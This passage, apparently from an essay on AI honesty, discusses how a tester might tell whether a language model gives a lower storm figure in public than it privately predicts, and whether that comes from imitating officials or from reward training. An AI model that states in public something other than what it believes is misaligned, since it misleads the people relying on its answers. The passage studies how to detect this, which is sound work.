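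Even then, the tester has to know what the system learned to predict. If it learned to predict harbour officials who play down storms, it would also give a lower figure in public, and that figure would accurately predict what the officials say. Bengio and colleagues' design is meant to prevent this confusion by separating what people say from what is true. Most language models in use don't make that separation, and they are no longer pure predictors. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading ones as reinforcement-learning agents held close to a purely predictive model by a KL penalty. If one of these systems gave a lower figure in public, the cause could be the officials' statements it learned from or the later training with rewards. To find out which, the tester could put the same pair of questions to the predictive model the system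 was built from.
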